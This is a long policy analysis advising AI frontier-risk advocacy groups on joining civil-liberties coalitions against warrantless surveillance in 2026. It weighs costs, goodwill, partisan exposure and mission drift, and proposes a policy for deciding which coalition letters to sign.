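An alliance that lobbies Congress also needs a rule about compromises. Suppose House leaders offer to ban purchases of location data but not of browsing records. One organization may want to accept and another to refuse. The rule could require each organization to give the others 48 hours' notice before publicly accepting a partial offer, but let it make the final decision itself. Amash and Conyers could have accepted such a rule in 2015.

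A promise to stay is less believable when leaving is easy, though, and Levi and Murphy found that believable promises matter. A partial solution is to give each member a named task with a date, such as a two-page explanation of reidentification by March 1. In *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, Hojnacki argues that groups have a reason to contribute if it earns them a reputation as good advocates, but only when their allies can easily see what they did. Allies are more likely to notice a missing two-page explanation than a member's silence on a mailing list.

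### When an alliance is worth the meetings

An alliance is more useful than separate letters when the text under discussion keeps changing, because allies who have already agreed on what they would accept can respond by phone at any hour. In one night in April 2026, House leaders tried three extensions of different lengths, too quickly for a convener who needs days to collect signatures to respond.

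Regular contact also helps allies improve drafts before they are final. If a senator's staff proposed another compromise on mixed datasets like the one in the SAFE Act, a privacy lawyer in the alliance could ask the frontier-risk group the same afternoon whether it would work.

Separate letters are enough when the request is settled and nobody expects to negotiate. They may even work better when the partners' supporters dislike each other. A conservative office that would distrust a letter from Indivisible can read the one from Americans for Prosperity instead.

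The cost depends mostly on the role. A specialist who joins an hour-long call every two weeks, reads drafts for two hours a month and attends three congressional meetings a year would spend about 60 hours a year. At the salaries assumed for a campaign team, that would cost about $5,500, roughly as much as organizing one short letter. In the weeks before a vote, the hours could easily double.

Serving on a steering committee takes more time and money. *Join our Steering Committee*, from Stop Killer Robots, advertised the commitment as "a few hours per month". Under the campaign's 2018 rules, unpaid members held a call every six weeks and tried to meet in person twice a year. They could be asked to step down after missing more than three meetings in a row. If each trip takes three days and reading takes three hours a month, a member spends almost 100 hours a year, worth about $9,000, plus perhaps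 $4,000 on travel.

Core members of a busy alliance can spend far more than that. A group that assigns two full-time people to write bill text, lobby and look after the other members spends $350,000 a year, nearly half the estimated cost of running its own campaign. It would also have less control than if it ran its own campaign, since the allies share the decisions.

An alliance can also become a campaign itself. Stop Killer Robots registered as a Swiss association and has an executive director in Geneva. In the year to March 2025, it gave its members $232,280 in small grants for work in 26 countries and several regions. Such an organization can offer its members money and training as well as meetings, but somebody has to raise the funds and manage the staff.

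When a frontier-risk group joins an alliance, it can protect itself by limiting the hours it will contribute, perhaps to 100 a year, and telling its allies the limit. They can then plan around it, and the group's director decides on any request for more time, instead of whoever is on the call agreeing to it as a favor.

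## Whether light support earns goodwill

Signing a single letter takes a group about five hours and costs about $450. A group that gives an alliance 100 hours a year contributes about twenty times as much time. Because signing takes so little, a group with little interest in surveillance might also sign, perhaps because its funders like to see its name beside those of respected organizations. A lawyer at EPIC who reads a list of 133 names therefore can't tell which signers would still help if it became inconvenient.

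### When an act shows commitment

Economists call this a signalling problem. Suppose that some groups are committed to opposing surveillance and others are not, and that rights organizations can't see which are which. Both kinds gain something from being believed, such as early drafts and introductions. Let H be the value of these gains to a committed group, L their value to an uncommitted one, and C the cost of some act that rights organizations can observe. The act separates the two kinds only if

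L < C < H

If the act requires a sacrifice smaller than L, both committed and uncommitted groups will do it, and rights organizations can't tell them apart. If the sacrifice is larger than H, neither will make it just to be believed. H is usually larger than L because a committed group expects to use the trust for years, while an uncommitted one may only want a favorable quote for its next press release.

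The table gives an example with invented numbers. The committed group would gain $50,000 from being believed and the uncommitted group $5,000.

| Act | Cost | Committed group | Uncommitted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | $450 | Signs | Signs |
| A month of expert time | $15,000 | Gives it | Refuses |
| Grant | $100,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the month of expert time separates the two groups. It looks odd that the grant does not, since a large gift ought to show more commitment than a small one. But the grant does separate them if the committed group also cares about what the money achieves. Suppose that group thinks $100,000 for EPIC's work on data brokers would do $70,000 worth of good. The grant's net cost to it is then $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 it gains, so it gives. The uncommitted group sees no value in the work and still faces the full cost, so it does not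 give.

The example assumes that an uncommitted group gains much less from civil libertarians' trust than a sincere ally does. But a group that wanted them to defend an unpopular bill might gain just as much, and would willingly provide the month of expert time. In that case, rights organizations could learn more from a grant, which is a smaller sacrifice for a group that cares about the work, or from watching the group for several years.

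### Why cheap acts can still matter

Repeated signatures are stronger evidence of commitment than a single one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that EPIC thinks a new signer has a 50 percent chance of being committed. If committed groups always sign and 80 percent of uncommitted groups do, one signature raises that chance to 56 percent and three raise it to 66 percent. But if the subject leaves the news after the first letter, and only 40 percent of uncommitted groups sign each of the next two, three signatures raise it to 89 percent. Real committed groups miss letters, so the effect would be smaller. Still, a signature in a dull month is stronger evidence than one in March 2026, when everybody who worked on AI was talking about the Pentagon and Anthropic. By that standard, The Alliance for Secure AI's signature on the June 1 letter is stronger evidence than its signature in March.

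Support that takes only five hours of work can still carry significant political risk. On July 16, ARI was one of 30 signers of a letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) to the House Democrats who lead a commission on AI. The signers asked for mandatory bias testing and for a law confirming disparate impact liability, which lets people sue over discriminatory results without proving that anyone intended them. The Trump administration is trying to eliminate this kind of liability, so signing put ARI's relationships with its Republican contacts at real risk.

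A risky act can also send the wrong signal. In April, 14 organizations, including some that work on AI safety, asked Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports overriding state AI laws. In the Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), they accused the AI industry of "helping ICE terrorize our communities". Signing probably lost the safety groups some Republican goodwill, but a rights organization could still take their signatures as loyalty to the Democrats, or as self-defence against a super PAC that opposes the rules safety groups want.

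An unusual signer may help the convener even if it isn't very committed. Demand Progress had reason to be grateful to the few AI groups that signed in March, but that gratitude will probably fade as AI groups become regular signers. By May, ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute had all signed a letter about workers' rights, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The Future of Life Institute signed after the organizers had delivered the letter, when adding its name took very little commitment.

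### The Declaration and the March letter

The best-known possible exchange of support involves the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organized and Demand Progress Education Fund, Common Cause and Public Citizen endorsed. Fifteen days after the Declaration came out, the Institute signed Demand Progress's letter on data brokers.

The timing counts against the idea that the institute's signature earned it support. Hardin named Public Citizen as a supporter on March 4, so Public Citizen can't have been repaying the institute for signing the March 19 letter, which Public Citizen didn't sign anyway. Demand Progress Education Fund appears three places after Public Citizen on the Declaration's website, so it may have endorsed early too. If there was a trade, the institute was probably the one returning a favor. More likely there was no trade, because the institute had been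 condemning AI surveillance since 2024 and the Pentagon dispute had just made the subject urgent.

A wider comparison of the two lists is not much more encouraging. Besides the three frontier-risk groups, 130 organizations signed the March letter. By May, seven of them had endorsed the Declaration, counting Demand Progress, whose sister charity endorsed it. At least two of the seven, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, had supported it from the start. The ACLU, EPIC, the Brennan Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology signed the same letter as the institute but had not endorsed its Declaration two months later. This is hardly surprising, since endorsing the Declaration means agreeing to much more than signing the letter did.

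One of the seven is Tech Justice Law, apparently the same organization as the Tech Justice Law Project, which accused Anthropic in court of war crimes. An organization that critical of AI companies had good reason to like the Declaration's liability demands, whatever it thought of the institute.

ARI's experience is more useful because ARI did not sign in March, yet three months later it persuaded EPIC, the Brennan Center, Demand Progress and others to join its own letter on Section 702. Evidently, ARI did not need to sign in March to get their cooperation. It offered them a finished letter that asked for things they already wanted, which was probably a better reason to join than any earlier favor.

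The Leadership Conference and ARI come closest to exchanging support. The Leadership Conference signed ARI's surveillance letter in June, and ARI signed the Leadership Conference's civil rights letter four weeks later. Bias testing is further from catastrophic risk than most of what frontier-risk groups ask for. But ARI might have signed the July letter without any prompting, because it gives current harms as much weight as emerging risks and the two had already signed the workers' letter together. "Exchange" is therefore too strong a word. The two organizations have got used to working together, which may be more useful than one owing the other a favor.

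### Joint work on state AI laws

Frontier-risk groups and rights organizations worked together on state AI laws well before the surveillance letters of 2026. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. EPIC (2025) joined Demand Progress and more than 140 other organizations in opposing it, and the signers warned about discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". Encode led another coalition with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, three groups that work to protect young people online.

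The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In November 2025, supporters tried to put a similar ban into the defense bill. More than 250 organizations opposed this in a letter organized by Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left the ban out. Whistleblower organizations joined the opposition. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they cited a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of leading AI companies as an example of why insiders matter.

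This cooperation was impressive, but it is weak evidence of goodwill. In an exchange, help that a group has received or expects leads it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Here, every group had its own reason to act. Encode's main victories are state laws on frontier AI companies. EPIC wanted to protect state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, and complained when Colorado weakened that law in May 2026. A federal ban threatened all of this work. In a June 2025 letter to the Senate, signers convened by Demand Progress (2025) said that they would disagree about other parts of the budget bill.

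The joint work on state laws also began ten months before the March letter, so the surveillance letters can't have caused it. The work on state laws may instead have influenced the surveillance letters. Demand Progress had convened the big letters on state laws, so it already knew many people who worked on AI when it needed signers for a letter about surveillance.

The Trump administration gave neither side much reason to leave the coalition. Its March 2026 framework for a federal AI law would override state laws and does not cover algorithmic bias, biological risk or loss of control. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes the framework as an apparent attempt to split people worried about AI along party lines, using child safety and data centers to attract Republican voters.

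#### When the two sides' interests diverged

A harder test came in June 2026, when Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered frontier-risk groups something they wanted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest AI companies would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states could not regulate AI development for three years. A group that cared only about catastrophic risk might have accepted that deal.

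Demand Progress convened more than 130 organizations to oppose the Great American AI Act (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). The full text, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, is more sympathetic to frontier-risk groups than the headline suggests. The signers called the proposals on audits and enforcement legitimate, but wanted Congress to pass them without the freeze. They also argued that the freeze would weaken safety, because a company has to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon during training, and the freeze would block rules about training as rules about development.

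The Alliance for Secure AI signed, but Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute did not. The Alliance's support seems to have involved a sacrifice, since it opposed a bill containing audits that it might have wanted. But if the signers were right about bioweapons, the Alliance had its own reason to oppose the freeze. The other three may have hoped to improve the bill, or may have missed the deadline.

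Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill a step in the right direction.

The revised bill is an interesting test because it would mostly stop states from passing the laws that frontier-risk groups want. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce their general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. EPIC could therefore accept the bill with relatively little harm to its own work, while Encode would lose the chance to win more state laws like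 its first three.

EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, argued on December 1 that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This would help Encode, but EPIC has argued for it since at least 2025, so EPIC is probably acting on principle rather than doing Encode a favor. Trahan proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive, and if her proposal is adopted, the two sides may have nothing left to trade.

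### What rights organizations think of frontier-risk groups

None of the leading rights organizations seems to have published an assessment of the frontier-risk groups. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) comes closest. It draws on interviews with 40 people in the summer and fall of 2025, including three from the Brennan Center, two from the research institute Data & Society, and many funders. The quotations are anonymous, so readers can't tell which came from rights organizations.

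Fewer than 10 percent of the participants prioritized worries about superintelligent or runaway AI. One participant thought this reflected a disagreement about how well AI works. In this participant's view, people who expect AI to transform the world work on existential risk, while most of those who work on ethics and fairness think it doesn't work very well. This disagreement matters less for surveillance than for most subjects. A privacy lawyer may fear that an inaccurate system will put an innocent person on a watchlist, while a frontier-risk group may fear that an accurate one will find every dissident. Both could support the same limits on buying data.

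Some participants were unfriendly. One said that the existential risk community had skewed the discussion of AI agents, but made the same complaint about people who look only at current harms. Another wanted funders to stop pushing organizations to agree, saying that so much collaboration leads to groupthink. A frontier-risk funder that made joint letters a condition of its grants could easily lose goodwill.

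Others were more encouraging. One participant saw no fundamental difference between the fear that AI will erase human agency and the fear that a small group will use AI to concentrate power, which sounds like the Future of Life Institute's own view. Shevin and colleagues also see common ground in corporate accountability and independent testing of AI systems.

These interviews are good evidence of how people in the field argue, but they don't reliably show how many hold each view. Shevin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaned heavily toward funders concerned with near-term harms. The interviews also predate the Pentagon dispute, which gave the two sides a much better reason to talk.

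Rights organizations' joint work shows some distance from groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute. EPIC, Demand Progress Education Fund and the Distributed AI Research Institute signed a joint statement on AI posted by the AI Now Institute. Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not, though perhaps nobody asked them. EFF has also told Congress that limits on releasing models are unnecessary. That is a real policy disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily mean that EFF dislikes the people who want such limits.

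Some people on the safety side are just as wary. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety. He fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would let passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem take over, and gives the argument about data centers' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggests the groups could meet regularly to look for a common aim. Many of the groups already agree on a ban on buying Americans' data, though this is a more modest aim than the one she has in mind.

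### The charge that catastrophic risk is a distraction

The most serious complaint about frontier-risk groups is that they draw attention away from people AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes the argument that devoting limited talent, money and attention to unlikely disasters leaves less for harms that are already happening, especially to marginalized communities.

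*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides a version of the distraction charge into two steps. First, talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment. Second, if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. The paper disputes the first step, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. It adds that many of those who worry also care about present harms and want oversight now. But it concedes that some distraction is possible when people speak only of abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harm.

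This answers the charge of hype well, but is weaker against the charge of diverting limited resources. That second charge often fails for money, because a donor like Jaan Tallinn would probably not have funded bias audits instead. It is more plausible for attention, since a congressional aide who spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend it on tenant screening. Even so, the White House framework left out both bias and catastrophic risk, while child safety and energy got their own sections. That is only one document, but if either camp had been crowding out the other, the framework should have covered at least one of their issues.

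The charge can damage a frontier-risk group even if it is mostly wrong. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying safety to existential risk may create resistance among people who reject predictions about that risk. A group that works on surveillance can avoid much of this resistance by talking about what agencies do now with the data they buy, and not raising extinction in the same meetings. It also has to be consistent, because rights organizations will remember if it signs a letter about data brokers and a few months later calls present harms a sideshow.

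### How to measure goodwill

A frontier-risk group can look for four signs that its support has earned something.

| Sign | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to draft | A draft arrives while the group can still change the request | A sign-up form for a finished letter |
| Support for a frontier-risk bill | A rights organization endorses testing or audits in a bill that does nothing else for it | Joint opposition to a bill that hurts both |
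| Public defence | A rights organization objects in its own name when someone attacks the group | A friendly quotation in a shared press release |
| Cooperation after a disagreement | The next draft still arrives after the two have publicly opposed each other | Continued work on a subject where they always agreed |

Invitations are the easiest to count, but outsiders rarely see them. The group should note the date of each draft it receives, who sent it, and whether the sender accepted any changes. It should start before it signs anything, or it can't tell whether the signature made a difference. A comparison with a similar group that didn't sign would help too, as ARI's case shows.

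Support for a frontier-risk bill would be better evidence. The organizations that called audits legitimate in June offered partial support, but they did so while asking Congress to reject the bill.

An organisation can publicly defend a group without feeling goodwill towards it. EFF and the ACLU defended Anthropic in court because they thought the government had punished it for speaking, and they would probably defend a frontier-risk group on the same principle even if they didn't like it. If they objected to an ordinary political attack on the group, such as a super PAC's advertisement, that would be stronger evidence of goodwill.

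The group could also have someone independent conduct anonymous interviews each year with ten policy directors at rights organizations, asking which AI groups they would call for help with a draft and which they would avoid. This would take about 40 hours and cost around $3,700 at the salaries used earlier. Ten people are enough to reveal a bad reputation, but not to measure a small improvement.

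Cooperation after a disagreement is the hardest sign of goodwill to fake, and ARI and Demand Progress provide a mild example. On June 18, Demand Progress signed ARI's surveillance letter and released its own letter against the Obernolte-Trahan draft, without ARI's signature. Four weeks later, ARI and Demand Progress's lobbying arm both signed the Leadership Conference's letter, which opposed any preemption. However, ARI's absence from the earlier letter may not have reflected a real disagreement.

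A better test may come early in 2027, when the new House could take up the FRONTIER Act as the Section 702 deadline approaches. Encode and EPIC might then be on opposite sides of the AI bill in the same month that EPIC seeks help on surveillance. If EPIC still sends Encode an early draft, that would be better evidence of goodwill than Encode could get from another year of signing letters.

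## Partisan exposure and mission drift from light support

A frontier-risk group that wins EPIC's trust may lose the trust of a Republican senator. Its staff may also spend more and more of their time on work that has little to do with catastrophic risk. Both risks depend on more than what a letter requests. In the first half of 2026, campaigners sent Congress several letters seeking similar limits on surveillance, but signing some would have been much riskier than signing others.

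### Four letters with similar requests

| Letter | Recipients | Main request | Typical wording | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | All members of Congress | Block funding for ICE, or at least its purchases of surveillance technology | ICE's "reign of terror" | 49 on the online list |
| March 12 | Six senior Democrats | Four reforms to Section 702 | "Stephen Miller's warrantless surveillance agenda" | 90 |
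| April 10 | House members of both parties | Three of the same four reforms | The Founders' vision of "Constitutional liberty" | Americans for Prosperity alone |
| June 11 | 42 House Democrats | A warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole | "the Trump administration's mass surveillance agenda" | 103 |

No frontier-risk group signed any of the four. This is weak evidence that these groups were being cautious, because the April letter was not open to other signers and the conveners of the other three may not have asked them to sign.

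The March and April letters show how much wording and recipients matter. According to Free Press' *Massive Coalition Calls on Democratic Leadership to Stand Firm Against Trump* (2026), the group's lobbying arm helped organize the March signers. They sent their letter, Free Press' *Reauthorization of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), to Democratic leaders and copied only other Democrats. They wanted the same four reforms as the June 1 coalition, but argued for them partly by attacking Miller, a senior White House adviser.

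Americans for Prosperity (2026) left out only the reform on outside lawyers for the surveillance court. Its lobbyist wrote about the oath of office and the Fourth Amendment, warned that churches and small businesses might have to hand over their visitors' data, and did not criticize any politician. A Republican aide could give that letter to a member without comment but would have to explain away much of the March 12 letter, even though the policy is almost the same.

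The March conveners had good reason to write as they did, because they needed Democrats to vote against a renewal, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump is more likely to do so after imagining Miller with the power. But the same argument would hurt a group that also needs Republican votes for a bill on testing AI models.

Signers of the June 11 letter risked annoying both parties. Demand Progress (2026) and Free Press Action addressed it to the 42 House Democrats who had voted for the three-year renewal in April, and told them that such a vote was "co-signing" Trump's agenda. The recipients included Jim Himes and House Democratic Caucus chair Pete Aguilar. Local Indivisible groups made up 28 of the 103 signers.

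The conveners' publicity was even more partisan. They announced the letter under the headline *100+ Civil Society Groups Ask Dems to Reject Trump and Support Privacy* (2026). On June 2, Demand Progress and 17 other organizations had launched "Trump's Favorite Democrats", a campaign against the same 42 members (*New Campaign Targets Pro-Trump, Pro-Surveillance Democrats*, 2026). Demand Progress and The Alliance for Secure AI had both signed the politically neutral June 1 letter. The Alliance was not part of the campaign, but an angry Democratic office might assume that it was.

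A signer can at least write its own announcement. EPIC (2026) described the June 11 letter more calmly and pointed out that members of both parties had introduced the reform bills.

Signers may not even know who their co-signers will be. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, organized the January letter after ICE agents had killed several people. The online version, Fight for the Future's *Congressional Letter* (2026), lists five organizations missing from the emailed one, including the Democratic Socialists of America. An AI group might have supported the request to stop ICE from using data brokers, but the signers also called the killings "executions". Three days later, Fight for the Future (2026) named seven Democrats and accused them of betrayal for voting to fund the Department of Homeland Security. All seven were among the 42 recipients in June.

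Criticism of the Department of Homeland Security can be easier for Republicans to accept when it quotes a Republican they agree with. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee* (2026), sent in February, condemned deaths in ICE custody but also quoted the committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, who had once opposed extending the Patriot Act as a "permanent expansion of a police state".

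Events after a group signs a letter can change what its signature means. The Alliance signed the June 1 letter one day before Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting intelligence chief. A week later, Republican leaders had a page titled *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). When the House rejected a three-week extension on June 11, The Washington Times (2026) presented the vote as part of a Democratic protest against Pulte. By then, it was easy to mistake a request for a warrant rule for support for that protest, which the Alliance could not have foreseen.

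A group can skip the partisan letters and still support the cause. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Wikimedia Foundation and the libertarian Libertas Institute all signed the March 19 and June 1 letters, but not the partisan ones of March 12 and June 11. They may have been too busy to sign those two, but a frontier-risk group that made the same choices would be doing what respected organizations have done.

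### The Future of Life Institute's partners in Florida and Washington

On March 9, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life* (Hardin, 2026) describes two projects, a course to teach crisis counselors to recognize harm from chatbots and an online form for reporting such harm to the state. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said DeSantis was "showing what real leadership looks like".

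Ten days later the institute signed the March 19 letter on data brokers, along with Indivisible and MoveOn, which both campaign against Republicans. Demand Progress named all three in one sentence of its press release, just after accusing Speaker Mike Johnson of trying to "ram" the bill through the House.

The institute is helping Florida decide what to teach its counselors and which AI harms to record, and it can cite the partnership when it approaches other Republican governors. It could lose both advantages if Florida officials began to see it as an ally of Indivisible and finished the course with someone else.

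The letter itself gave them little reason to, since the signers wrote to the leaders of both parties and mentioned neither Trump nor Miller. DeSantis also disagrees with the White House about AI. Central Florida Public Media (2025) reported in December that he would go ahead with his own AI bill of rights despite Trump's executive order. He is therefore less likely than a White House official to resent a letter about federal surveillance.

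No loss of access seems to be documented for the institute in Florida or for any other frontier-risk group that signed a surveillance letter. This is only mildly reassuring, because officials rarely announce that they have stopped returning a group's calls. The institute's conservative allies have at least not deserted it in public, and Steve Bannon's name was still near the top of its Pro-Human AI Declaration in early December.

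The institute could also have lost support on the left over the partnership, since many of the March signers presumably dislike DeSantis. Yet Demand Progress featured the institute prominently in its release only ten days after Aguirre's praise. The institute may have more freedom than most groups because it has well-known friends on both sides, whereas a small group with two Republican contacts could lose one of them over a single letter.

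### Experiments on political positions and trust

The best evidence that politics can damage a trusted organization comes from a study of the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how Americans reacted to the endorsement. In the summer of 2021, half of the participants read a summary of it, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

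Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations less well informed than those who had not. That is more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters who had not read about it. They also rated the journal 0.63 standard deviations less impartial. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23 percent of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37 percent of those who had not. Those who had read about it also trusted American scientists in general slightly less.

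*Nature* gained very little in return. Biden supporters thought it slightly better informed, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of either candidate.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure there would be one. This should worry groups like Encode and ARI, which present themselves as working with both parties, because people who believe that would be more surprised to see them take a side.

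An endorsement is still quite different from a policy letter. A journal that endorses a candidate asks readers to accept everything that candidate stands for, while a group that wants a warrant rule asks for one change that Mike Lee and Ron Wyden both support. US tax law similarly lets charities do some lobbying but bars them from supporting or opposing candidates.

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues tested how policy advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. In some versions he only described new evidence, while in others he called for action or backed a specific policy. One of the researchers explains in The Conversation that Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not noticeably when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants.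 The researchers did not test partisan statements, and people might have reacted differently to an institution, according to Eos.

More confrontational behavior seems to damage a scientist's reputation slightly. For *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026), Thürmer, Braid and colleagues showed 491 Americans profiles of two climate scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. A second experiment, with 636 people and a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience, also found less trust in the scientist's whole field.

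The March 12 and June 11 letters fall between advocacy and endorsement. Their signers asked for specific reforms but also attacked Trump's administration in an election year. Zhang says nobody has tested whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticizing Trump without endorsing Biden, so the size of this risk is unknown.

There is some evidence that a politician's name can matter by itself. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments in which Trump's endorsement of a COVID vaccine reduced people's intention to get it by 9 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 points without widening the gap. Someone reading a letter that attacks Miller may likewise react to the name before considering the warrant rule, although an attack is different from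 an endorsement.

Donors may be more forgiving than voters. *Do Nonprofit Responses to Social Movements Influence Public Perceptions* (Kim, Russell and Frumkin, 2025) found that a nonprofit's response to a social justice movement changed how people saw it but did not significantly change their willingness to donate or volunteer. *What keeps donors with you when things get contentious?* (Morehouse, Harrison and Dong), a survey of American donors, found that how a nonprofit engaged with its donors mattered more than the position it took. People who like a nonprofit may also be more inclined to think it listens to them, so this survey is weaker evidence than the experiments.

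None of these studies examined the few dozen congressional offices whose reaction matters most to a frontier-risk group. Their staff read advocacy letters every day and know that groups sign with partners they disagree with, so one signature may bother them less than it would bother a voter. But they also remember signatures longer than voters do, and may keep a list of who signed.

### Democratic control of Congress

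Letters to Democrats will look less partisan once the party takes over both chambers in January 2027. Three recipients of the March 12 letter, Hakeem Jeffries, Jamie Raskin and Jim Himes, are in line to lead the House and its judiciary and intelligence committees, so a group that writes to them in February will be addressing the people who control the bill.

Offending Democrats will do more harm to a frontier-risk group. Signing the June 11 letter would have rebuked the likely chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and one of the party's House leaders, and the group may need both of them for a bill on AI testing. Rights organizations can accept this harm more easily because Section 702 is central to their work.

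The case for keeping Republican contacts remains strong. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A law on testing frontier models will therefore probably need his signature or many Republican votes, as will surveillance reform.

Attacks on Miller will also be less useful when Democrats are writing the bill. In June, House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Statement on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (2026) quoted Raskin saying "it has never been our goal" to let the law lapse. He wanted to renew it with privacy protections, so the argument in 2027 will be about which protections are enough. A group can enter that argument more easily if its past letters were about what any government could do with the data. It could reuse the text of those letters under the next Democratic president, when many Democrats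 may again want a renewal without reforms, as they did in 2024.

### How one signature leads to another

Mission drift can start with an email, because a convener who has recruited a group once will keep it on the mailing list. In 2026, a group could have signed at least ten letters on warrantless surveillance, from a hearing in January until after the law lapsed. EPIC (2026) joined one on August 19, and coalitions sent two more in November. At five hours each, ten letters would take 50 hours and cost about $4,500.

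A group that signs one surveillance letter soon gets requests on other subjects, because the same conveners also work on immigration, labor and policing. Blue Avocado's *How to Take a Public Policy Stand, with Sample Criteria* says that some nonprofits receive requests as often as weekly. Even at three hours each, signing one a week would take about 156 hours a year, or a month of one person's working time.

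Refusing also becomes harder after the first signature. A group that has never signed a surveillance letter can say that it doesn't work on the subject. A group that signed one on March 19 has to explain why it objects to a letter on June 11 that makes much the same requests. Its real reason, that the text is too hostile to Trump, may offend the convener. Signing is easier, especially if the group's staff already agree with the letter.

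Staff and funders can come to expect the group to keep taking new positions on surveillance. An employee who handled three surveillance letters may want a fourth, and a funder who reads about the first three in a grant report may ask what comes next. If the group hires someone with privacy experience to deal with the requests, that person will find more to do. Each decision makes sense, but after two years the group may have a surveillance program that its board never decided to start.

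There seems to be no documented case of a frontier-risk group drifting this way, though the account is plausible. The nearest example is ARI, which signed letters on workers' rights, surveillance and civil rights within about three months in 2026. But ARI has always covered current harms as well as emerging risks, so these letters fit its mission. Encode moved in the opposite direction: it used to press for limits on facial recognition and now works mostly on other issues, including catastrophic risk.

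The lists of signers also suggest that drift is not automatic, since signing one letter didn't usually lead a group to sign the next. None of the three frontier-risk groups that signed on March 19 joined the June 11 letter, and only about 40 of the 133 March signers did. The lists don't show how much time anyone spent.

### A policy for deciding what to sign

A written policy makes refusals easier, because staff can point to a rule that existed before the request arrived. Several nonprofits have published theirs. A frontier-risk group could combine the best parts into six steps:

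1. Find the link to the mission. The employee who wants to sign names the existing position that covers the request and says what would happen if the group did not sign. League of Women Voters Minnesota's *Policies & Guidance* requires both. If the honest answer is that nothing would happen, the group needs another good reason to sign.
2. Check the text. River Network's *Sample Sign On Procedure* (2019) suggests signing only if the group can explain every major point and the text contains little "extreme language". For a legal claim outside its expertise, the group should ask a lawyer who knows the field.
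3. Check the company. The group asks the convener who will receive the letter, who else has signed, what the press release says, and whether the convener plans a related campaign. NFID (2025), a foundation that works on infectious diseases, signs only letters from its partners or from coalitions it belongs to.
4. Limit the time. The group might allow five hours per letter and 40 hours a year, enough for eight letters. It should also ask for at least three business days' notice, as the League does.
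5. Get approval. The policy director can approve a letter that goes to both parties and attacks no politician. Any other letter also needs the executive director and a board member. NFID requires three members of its executive committee for every letter, which is safer but slower.
6. Review the results. In Blue Avocado's sample policy, positions expire after a year unless the board renews them. The group should keep a record of every request, including those it refused, and look once a year at the hours spent and any complaints from either party.

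The League also lets two trusted partners add its name to certain letters without asking each time. A frontier-risk group should not do this for surveillance letters, because the same convener sent a neutral one in March and a hostile one in June.

### The policy applied to two letters

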